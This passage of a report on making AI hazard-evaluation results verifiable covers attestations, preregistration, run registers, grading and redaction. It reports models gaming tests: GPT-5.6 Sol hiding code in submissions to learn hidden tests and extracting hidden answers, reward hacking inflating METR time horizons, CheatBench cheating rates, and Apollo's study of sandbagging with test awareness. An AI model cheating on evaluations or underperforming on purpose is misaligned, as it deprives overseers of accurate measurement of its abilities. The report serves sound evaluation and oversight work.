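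Asad and Grunseid ran their speed tests on a processor from the Xeon 6 family, which Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists as affected. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has indicated that it can't fix the problem with a software update to existing chips.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope and expect customers to trust whoever runs the data centre. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are meant to stop. This objection matters for AI tests when the developer owns the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop physical attackers, and they present their design as compatible with the Intel and AMD technologies that Chuang and colleagues later broke. None of the three attacks targeted Amazon's Nitro,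 which the prototype used.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by running the test in a data centre that neither side controls and accepting attestations only from specific chips known to be there. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But every additional enclave holds the weights and the questions, so a break in any one could leak both.

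### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader would not have to trust a chip, only the mathematics and the software that implements it. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a digest that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a proof that a model with those weights gives this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

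South and colleagues proposed such proofs for model evaluations in 2024, but Schnabl and colleagues describe that approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Karvonen and colleagues quote speeds for two systems. One, from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and each new token requires one pass. The other, from 2025, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the second rate, proving one 300-token answer would take about nine days, and proving Heron's 100 answers one after another would take about two and a half years. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged the method computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

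Replay is the practical substitute today. It can be used to check much the same thing at a small fraction of the cost, but only if the developer trusts the auditor with the weights and the public trusts the auditor to report honestly.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Bicakci writes that an attestation can show that the approved model and software processed an unmodified input and that nobody changed the output. It is not evidence that the test was good. If Heron's evaluator wrote 100 questions about baking for a biology test, an enclave would still produce a valid attestation. It would also produce one if the evaluator made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or if the model deliberately underperformed.

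Like a signature, an attestation doesn't reveal errors in the approved software. In a cyber test, the practice network would also have to be inside the protected area. Otherwise the attestation would cover the model's commands but wouldn't show whether the replies came from the practice target or, as in the Irregular cases, from a real company.

Someone also has to read the test whose digest appears in the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and code in advance and keep them secret from the developer so that it can't prepare. The public sees only the digest, so it has to rely on the regulator's judgement that the questions were worth asking.

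## How can a reader know that no runs were left out?

A reader cannot find a missing run by checking the runs that Heron's evaluator registered, just as the email agent's own log could not reveal the missing email. The reader needs separate evidence of how many runs took place.

### How far the choice of run can move a score

Suppose Heron has a 50% chance of answering each of its 100 questions correctly. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), which is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator runs the test ten times and the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest and highest will lie, on average, about 1.54 standard errors from the centre:

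lowest of ten ≈ 50 − 1.54 × 5 = 42.3

highest of ten ≈ 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7

Suppose the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more. Heron's true score is 50%, so it should get them. A single run would fall below the threshold by chance about 16% of the time, but the lowest of ten runs would do so about 82% of the time. A reader would have no reason to suspect a score of 42%, since an honestly reported single run will sometimes produce it. A company that wanted to advertise its model's cyber skills could instead publish the highest run. The average of all ten runs would be much more accurate than any one of them, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

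When a model is run repeatedly on 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score can be at most five percentage points. Real models get some questions right every time and others never, so their scores vary less. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the variation by running 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. One combination averaged 23.9%, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Across all 12, the gap between the lowest and highest run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores on smaller sets of tasks, such as the 40 in Cybench, would usually vary more. The paper adds that published studies too rarely state how many runs a score is based on.

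### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from a general leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, rather than from hazard tests, and the companies there wanted high scores. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote on which is better. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength, much as chess ratings do.

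*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and never had to publish most of the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard.

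They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much chance alone could affect the results. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some providers knew of the option.

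The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain. The paper's main text gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 points from ten. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Much of the difference probably arises because Arena simulated identical models, so its figure measures only luck, while Singh and colleagues assumed variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

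Arena's stronger argument is that it keeps collecting votes, so a lucky score moves back towards the true one. A hazard test doesn't keep collecting data in this way. If a developer tests 20 versions of Heron and releases the one with the lowest biology score, that version may really be less dangerous, but its score is probably too low as well. The developer could correct for this by retesting the chosen version and publishing the new score.

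The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address the most interesting point, the unpublished scores of the other variants. With those scores, the public could see how well a company usually does, as well as how well it did once.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy*, published in September 2025 when the organisation was called LMArena, marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena had originally promised this mark only where a company tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* stated that nobody could pause or stop the test of a public model once it had begun, and that Arena would release the score. But under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may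 still test several private variants, receive the results confidentially and withdraw a variant early. Arena has therefore not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

Researchers have been able to measure selective reporting in medicine because drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. The FDA's files therefore list these trials whether or not the companies published them.

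In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group compared this list with the medical journals. The FDA had files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and considered 38 of the trials positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in a form that the researchers judged to convey a positive result. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies and authors had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

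A requirement to register trials took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much. The new rules may have helped, but a comparison of two groups of drugs can't prove it.

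Registration also does little good if nobody compares the plan with the report. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of 105 depression trials, found ten negative trials that had been published as positive. Their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. The researchers could detect this only because they had the FDA's reviews.

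### Lodging the test plan first

An AI evaluator can create a similar outside record by registering its test plan before the first run. Heron's plan might specify five runs of 100 questions, the settings and grader to be used, and the average of all five runs as the score to publish. If the plan contains hazardous information, the evaluator can register a digest of it and give the text to a trusted third party.

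McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for biological and chemical tests requires a model report to state, at a minimum, which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer had committed to that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Such a commitment makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether the test's designers filed a verifiable, dated plan before they built the test.

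The plan has to cover settings as well as the number of runs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a psychology experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment was run on language models in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are therefore asked to specify the exact model version, full prompts, limits on retries, and rules for excluding refused or garbled answers.

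A dishonest evaluator could still run the test in secret and then file a plan that suits the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevents this by registering a plan before the models exist. Under that plan, filed on 25 March 2026, the first eligible new model is the real test and later ones are exploratory. An outside evaluator could do much the same by filing its plan before it gets access to Heron. The method gives less assurance when a developer tests its own model, because the developer can try out early versions throughout training.

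### Counting the runs

A plan for five runs doesn't stop an evaluator from carrying out ten. To make extra runs visible, the evaluator can give every run a number and register it in a public log before sending the first probe, then register the result at the end. An entry with a start and no result would need an explanation. The evaluator also can't wait for the score before deciding whether a run counts. Heron's register might look like this:

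| Run | Purpose | Requests | Outcome | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debugging | 10 | Finished | Not scored |
| 2 | Exploratory, first prompt | 60 | Finished | 23 |
| 3 | Exploratory, second prompt | 60 | Finished | 31 |
| 4 | Final | 100 | Finished | 48 |
| 5 | Final | 37 | Abandoned after a server fault | 17 |
| 6 | Final | 100 | Finished | 53 |

An evaluator could leave a run out of the register, so the register's total number of requests has to match a count that someone else keeps. The six runs add up to 367 requests. If the developer's usage records show 467 requests from the evaluator's account, the missing 100 could be a whole run. The evaluator and developer could find out by matching their logs call by call, but the two totals are enough to show that the register doesn't account for every request.

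This check fails if the evaluator has a second account or the developer helps to conceal the run. It also fails if the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, or if the developer is testing its own model. A cloud host's bills might show how much computing time a developer used, but probably not which jobs were tests. An outsider would need to see the list of jobs on the developer's machines, and would still have to trust that it was complete.

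An evaluation needs rules for when to stop or repeat a test, because interim scores can influence that decision. If the evaluator keeps repeating Heron's test until one run scores below 45%, the chance of getting such a score is 16% on the first run, 40% within three runs and 82% within ten. A plan can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and listing the faults that justify a restart. Someone still has to decide whether a fault occurred, and people tend to search harder for faults after a surprising score. The evaluator should therefore apply the same checks to every run and let a person who hasn't seen the scores decide which runs to discard.

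The published report should also list every abandoned run, with the reason, the time of the decision and the score so far. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, similarly fixed its stopping criteria in advance, limited how often the system could be modified, and kept all failed attempts. The evaluator writes the reasons for abandoning runs, so a reader can't take them at face value. But if the abandoned runs of a biology test consistently scored higher than the finished ones, the reader would have reason to ask why.

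### Room for exploratory work

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, seems to conflict with a fixed plan. An evaluator can't know in advance which prompt or tool will work best with a new model. An evaluator who had to keep to a first guess might report that a dangerous model was harmless.

The evaluator can avoid this by labelling exploratory and confirmatory runs separately. It experiments freely on one set of questions, then fixes the settings, files the plan and runs the final test on questions it hasn't used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording every setting tried, including those discarded. Vaccaro likewise considers it acceptable to try 15 prompts before choosing one, provided that readers learn about the other 14.

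Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. If Heron's evaluator keeps only 25 of its 100 questions for the final test, the standard error for a single run rises from 5 to 10 points. Writing more questions is the best solution, but good questions about hazardous biology are likely to be expensive because they require experts. The International Network notes that the size of the tuning set matters more than its share of the questions, so an evaluator with many questions can keep a larger proportion for the final test.

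Exploratory results also belong in the report, because a hazard test is meant to measure what a model can do as well as what it does on average. If Heron once gave complete and correct instructions for a dangerous procedure, that answer is still evidence of the ability even if Heron scores low in the final test. The evaluator should report the answer as an exploratory finding and state how many attempts it took, since one success in three attempts suggests a much more usable ability than one in 500.

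## How does a transcript become a published finding?

Even when a register accounts for every run, people have to turn the transcripts into a finding, and their decisions can change the result. Suppose Heron's evaluator registers run 7, a final run of 100 new questions, and gives the model a computer. The grader marks 48 answers correct. A reviewer then notices that Heron copied four of them from an answer file left on the computer. If the evaluator counts those four as correct, the score is 48%. If it counts them as wrong, the score is 44%. If it discards the four questions, Heron has 44 correct answers out of 96, or 45.8%. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at 45% or above, so the developer avoids them only if the evaluator counts the four answers as wrong.

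The table lists the decisions between the transcript and the published finding.

| Stage | Decision | Who usually takes it | Record that would let someone else repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Is the answer correct? | A person, a program or a model | Transcript, answer key, grader's version and instructions, reason for the mark |
| Review | Did the model earn the mark as intended? | Evaluator's staff | Written rule on cheating, flagged transcripts, each reviewer's ruling |
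| Exclusion | Which transcripts count? | Evaluator | List of exclusions with reasons, and the score with and without them |
| Averaging | How do the marks combine into one figure? | Analyst | File of final marks and the code for the calculation |
| Threshold | Does the figure call for action? | Developer | Dated threshold and any other evidence considered |
| Wording | What does the report claim? | Report's authors | Drafts, with the evidence for each claim |
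| Developer's review | What must come out? | Developer's legal and communications staff | Drafts before and after, with a reason for each change |
| Correction | Does an error change the finding? | Publisher | Old and new figures, cause and date |

### Model graders

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but open-ended answers need a person or a model. A model grader is as sensitive to its version, prompt and settings as the model under test. The evaluator should therefore freeze all of these before the final run, along with any sample answers in the prompt and the code that extracts the mark. If one of them has to change later, the evaluator should re-mark every transcript with the new version, or some answers will have been graded more strictly than others.

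The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to keep the grader's logs. These record the reason for each mark, so it remains available even after a company retires the grading model.

Evaluators also need to know how often the model grader agrees with people. Suppose an expert re-marks 40 of Heron's answers, chosen at random, and agrees with the model grader on 36 of them. Agreement of 90% sounds good, but the direction of the errors matters. If the model grader was too generous in two cases and too strict in two, the errors cancel out. If it was too generous in all four, it overstated the score on the sample by ten percentage points. The evaluator can use the sample to correct the full score:

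corrected score = model grader's score on all answers − (model grader's score on the sample − expert's score on the sample)

If the full score is 48% and the sample scores are 50% and 40%, the corrected score is 38%, which is the full score minus the 10-point gap between the sample scores. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network suggests. A sample of 40 leaves a wide margin of error, so the report should give the sample size as well as the correction.

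A model that agrees with experts on one kind of judgement may disagree with them on another. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 models and found that the models' assessments of how serious the questions were differed significantly from those of experts. An evaluator who wants a model to judge how dangerous an answer is should therefore compare its judgements of danger with those of experts, even if it marks factual answers well.

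### Two models that cheated

The best published evidence of how much later decisions can matter comes from METR's tests of general autonomy, which don't measure help with weapons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Reward hacking, or earning marks through unintended shortcuts, can make the time horizon look longer than it is.

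METR runs each task six times, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. The initial scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

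With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on what METR did with the cheating once it had found it. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

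| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would have made the estimate more than 20 times as high.

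A small example shows why a few rulings can have such a large effect. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form:

log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = *a* − *b* × log(task length)

Suppose a model attempts ten two-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and succeeds at eight of the short ones and five of the long ones. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 16 hours. Reviewers then find that it cheated in three of the five long successes. If they count these as failures, the success rate on long tasks falls to 20% and the time horizon to about 5.7 hours. If they discard them, the model has two successes in seven long attempts and a time horizon of about 7 hours. Either way, changing three of the 20 results cuts the estimate by more than half. In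 the real case, discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. This matters more in a hazard test, where a low score is reassuring. In a cyber test, cheating may demonstrate a dangerous skill, since breaking into the scoring system is a form of hacking. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should choose the main rule before seeing the scores and publish the result under the other rules too, as METR did.

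The rule also affects comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates don't carry over directly to other tests, but a strict rule would probably lower Grok's score much more than Claude's.

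Reviewers also need the exact task instructions, because what counts as a forbidden strategy depends on them. METR believes the wording of instructions and prompts can also influence how often a model cheats. Two people should rule on each doubtful transcript separately, without knowing whether the score is above or below the threshold. Both rulings should stay on file, even if they differ.

### Exclusions and averages

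Evaluators may also set transcripts aside for reasons other than cheating. OpenAI lists four other problems that can distort a score: refusals, broken tasks, questions whose answers the model saw in training, and deliberate underperformance. Removing questions that the model may have seen in training usually lowers the score, while removing refusals that the grader marked as wrong raises it. An evaluator who looked for only one kind of problem could therefore shift the result even with a good reason for each exclusion.

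For this reason, the exclusion list needs an entry for each transcript a reviewer examined, whether the reviewer kept or removed it. An auditor could then see whether the reviewers examined Heron's wrong answers as closely as its right ones.

The analyst then has to choose how to summarize the results. The International Network distinguishes average accuracy, which describes typical performance, from worst-case figures, which suit risk assessment. Even one correct answer to a dangerous question can matter, so the plan should specify which figure the report will compare with the threshold.

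The margin of error also depends on the statistical method. NIST analysed the results of 22 AI models on three public question sets and found that a type of statistical model called a GLMM often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Two analysts with the same marks could therefore publish different margins, so the archive should include the analysis code and the version of each software package it uses.

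METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curve. But they would need the transcripts of the disputed runs to repeat the reviewers' rulings on cheating.

### From a figure to a claim

Heron answered 44 of 100 questions correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 35% to 54%. The score is below the 45% threshold, but Heron's true ability could be above it. A framework should therefore specify whether the developer must act when the score reaches 45% or when the upper end of the interval does. Under the second rule, Heron would need the stronger safeguards.

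Developers and evaluators often base a finding on more than one test. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because METR didn't trust its own measurement, it based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well have been the best judgement available, but someone with every METR transcript would still need OpenAI's scores and the records behind them to repeat it.

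Wording can also turn a limited result into a broad claim. "Heron cannot troubleshoot laboratory protocols" goes far beyond "Heron answered 44 of 100 questions correctly with these prompts and this budget". OpenAI's playbook mentions a UK AISI cyber range where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises that the report call such a result a lower bound.

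Leaving out a qualification can mislead readers as much as a wrong number. Apollo, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might get its abilities removed or its release blocked. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. A report that stated only that GPT-5.5 had not underperformed would have been accurate, but readers would have had no reason to wonder whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

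### The developer's review

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications team had to review and approve the text before METR could publish its results. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the same arrangement. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It considers such reviews reasonable because developers need to be able to share technical details safely.

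The contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers have only its word that the review did not change the conclusions.

An evaluator could provide better evidence by getting a timestamp for the digest of its draft before sending the draft to the developer. It would then keep the draft, the revised version and a list of changes, each labelled as a factual correction, a confidential detail or a change to a conclusion. The public report could give the number of changes under each label. If a dispute arose, a regulator or other trusted reader could compare the two versions, and the digest would show that the evaluator hadn't altered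 the original draft after the timestamp.

### Corrections after publication

METR keeps a dated list of updates on its time-horizon page. On 3 March 2026, it noted that it had corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements. Regularization keeps the curve from following the data too closely. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, it kept the older figures available under a separate version number, so readers can tell which version an old citation refers to.

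The work needed to correct a finding depends on where the error was. An analyst can fix a mistake in the calculation by running new code on the same marks. If the grader was faulty, somebody has to mark the transcripts again. If a reviewer discovers cheating months later, the evaluator has to reopen its rulings and look for the same trick in other transcripts. None of this is possible if the evaluator kept only the final score.

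A correction should give the old and new figures and identify every published claim that used the old one. Suppose the developer has already released Heron without the stronger safeguards when fixing a bug in the grader raises Heron's score from 44% to 47%. Because the release decision relied on the old score, the evaluator should notify the developer directly as well as correct the number online, and the developer should state publicly whether its decision still stands.

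### What current guidance asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, covers these stages in the most detail. If people marked the answers, the report should describe them and say how closely they agreed. If a model marked the answers, the report should identify the model and any changes made to it, and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other model graders. Under STREAM, the report should also state how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant. The standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a report that describes a poor test well can still meet it.

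In a companion study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, McCaslin's team applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions used to draw out the model's abilities.

Other guidance covers different parts of the process:

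| Guidance | Status and scope | Grading and exclusions | Link from a claim to stored records |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Version 1, August 2025; chemical and biological question sets | Description of graders and checks on them | No such item in the checklist |
| AI 800-2 (NIST) | Public draft, January 2026; automated benchmarks | One of three parts covers analysis and reporting | NIST's announcement doesn't mention one |
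| International Network | July 2026; automated tests, but not interpretation of results | Grader's logs, checks against human marks | Evaluators should keep full logs and be able to trace results to the exact test version |
| Playbook (OpenAI) | May 2026; outside evaluations of frontier models | Which successes the evaluator disqualified, and why | Asks for supporting evidence, but not for a link to logs |

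The International Network's guidance comes closest to a chain of custody. The Network advises evaluators on what to keep, but doesn't ask them to cite a particular log beside each published number. It also leaves most problems specific to agent tests to other documents, although both METR cases involved agents.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, adds that evaluators should disclose the grader's prompt and version, the extent to which people checked its grades, and any conflicts of interest. These details would be useful additions to a custody record, but the post's recommended disclosures don't include a link to stored logs either.

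NIST took comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, until 31 March 2026. On 24 November, it published another draft, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on tests that measure how much a model helps people. ("SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, as in CAISSI's new name.) NIST is inviting comments on this draft until 22 February, and evaluators could propose that reports cite the records behind each number.

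### A model entry

Such a reference could fit in a short table in the report's appendix. For run 7, Heron's evaluator might publish this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron answered 44 of 100 questions correctly (44%; 95% confidence interval 35–54%) |
| Run and plan | Run 7, the only final run under plan 3; both in the public register |
| Log digest | Merkle root of the 100 transcripts: 9f3c…a41e |
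| Model tested | Version and safeguards as in the developer's signed statement, digest 27b0…5d18 |
| Grader | Grading model and version; marking guide 1.2, digest c86e…0f93; expert agreed on 36 of 40 marks, with two errors in each direction |
| Exclusions | None |
| Changed marks | Transcripts 12, 37, 58 and 90, from right to wrong, because Heron copied the answers; two reviewers agreed without knowing the score |
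| Score under other rules | 48% if the four marks stand; 45.8% without the four questions |
| Calculation | Final marks and code, digest 41d7…b2ca |
| Threshold | 45%; the interval includes it, so the result doesn't show that Heron's ability is below it |
| Developer's review | Two changes, both to remove confidential details; digests of both drafts in the register |
| Signatory | The evaluator's head of testing, with the date and a digital signature |
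| Corrections | None at publication; any later ones will appear in the register under run 7 |

The real entry would give each digest in full. The evaluator's software could fill in most of the fields, and the signatory would be responsible for the rest. Anyone could check the signature and look up the run in the public register. An auditor with access to the files could also recompute the digests and the score.

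The entry doesn't prove that the four rulings were right, but it identifies the transcripts involved, so a sceptic would need to read only four instead of 100. The evaluator would need at most seven digests per transcript to prove that those four belong to run 7.

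## How can results be checked when the transcripts are too dangerous to publish?

A sceptic who wants to check run 7 would start with the four transcripts in which Heron copied the answer. If the questions concern hazardous biology, the evaluator can't post those transcripts online, because a correct answer might help someone make a weapon. Transcripts that give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous could also do more harm if published.

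Publication would also spoil the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model might have seen the questions and score well without the skill. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to hold back a large share of a question set to reduce the risk substantially.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Common reasons for withholding a record are hazard, test security, trade secrets and classified information. The right remedy depends on who must not see the record.

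| Reason | Who must not see the material | When secrecy might end | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Anyone who might misuse it or leak it | Rarely, except for a weakness that the developer has fixed | Redaction, and supervised inspection of the original |
| Test security | Developers, and anyone who might put the questions online | When the evaluator retires the test | A commitment now, publication later |
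| Trade secrets | Competitors | When the technique is out of date or widely known | Confidentiality agreement, inspection on the developer's premises |
| Classified information | Anyone without clearance | When the government declassifies it | Inspection by cleared officials, who sign a public statement |

If a developer marks everything "confidential", readers can't tell which remedy to ask for or whether the developer is protecting the public or its own business. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore commits the company to disclosing each redaction in its public risk reports, usually with a brief reason. The reasons it lists are intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy, and legal obligations such as export controls.

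METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked such labels. METR read the report, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage, with all five redacted passages restored. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found the labels broadly fair, although one of the four passages labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained none. It judged that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included other facts that it had shared privately. Readers couldn't know to ask about those facts because the report showed no gap where they were left out.

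A redaction could carry a review date, because some secrets matter less with time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests sharing details of a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, likewise stresses that the factors behind such decisions change and need continuous monitoring.

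### Sealing an answer

A commitment lets an evaluator fix a secret record now and prove later that it hasn't changed. Suppose question 58 has four options and Heron chose B. If the evaluator publishes a plain digest of "B", anyone can find the answer by computing the digests of all four options and seeing which one matches.

The evaluator can prevent this by adding a salt, which is a random value:

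1. Its software generates a new 32-byte salt for this answer alone.
2. The software hashes the salt and the answer together: commitment = hash(salt, answer).
3. The evaluator registers the commitment publicly and keeps the salt and the answer secret.
4. To open the commitment, the evaluator gives both to an inspector, who repeats the hash and compares the result with the registered value.

An outsider can still guess the letter, but checking the guess would mean trying it with up to 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which no computer could do. If the hash function is sound, the evaluator also has no practical way to support a later claim that Heron chose C, because it would have to find a different salt that gives the same digest with "C".

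Nobody can open the commitment if the evaluator loses the salt. The rules should count a lost salt as a failed check, because otherwise an evaluator could avoid the check by claiming to have lost it.

A public salt gives much weaker protection. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing hazardous questions with hashed answers, so that developers can test their models without receiving the answer key. The question serves as the salt. This stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of digests on every question, but anyone can still test guesses. Bricman therefore advises against yes-or-no questions and recommends a deliberately slow hash function. One setting takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, trying 100,000 chemical names would take about 69 days on one core, but less than two hours on 1,000 cores. Bricman acknowledges that a language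 model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely names first.

The method also works only for answers that match the key character for character, so it can't mark a long laboratory protocol.

### Opening part of a record

Run 7 has 100 transcripts, and the evaluator can commit to all of them at once by using a salted digest of each as the leaves of a Merkle tree. An inspector who asks for transcript 58 receives it with its salt and at most seven other digests, which is enough to check it against the registered root without seeing the other 99 transcripts. Each transcript needs its own salt because the proof includes a neighbouring transcript's digest, which the inspector could otherwise use to test guesses about that transcript's contents.

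The evaluator can tie a redacted copy to its original in the same way. Before registering the root, the evaluator's software splits each transcript into small parts, such as sentences and tool calls, gives each part a salt, and combines the parts' digests into one digest for the transcript. To publish a redacted copy, the evaluator releases the harmless parts with their salts, and only the digests of the others. Readers can still compute the digest of the whole transcript, and it won't match if the evaluator has changed a visible word. Without the salts, a reader could uncover a very short redaction, such as the name of a pathogen, by trying every name on a list.

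The evaluator has to split the transcripts before registering the root. If it registered a single digest for each whole transcript, readers would need an inspector to confirm that a redacted copy matches the original.

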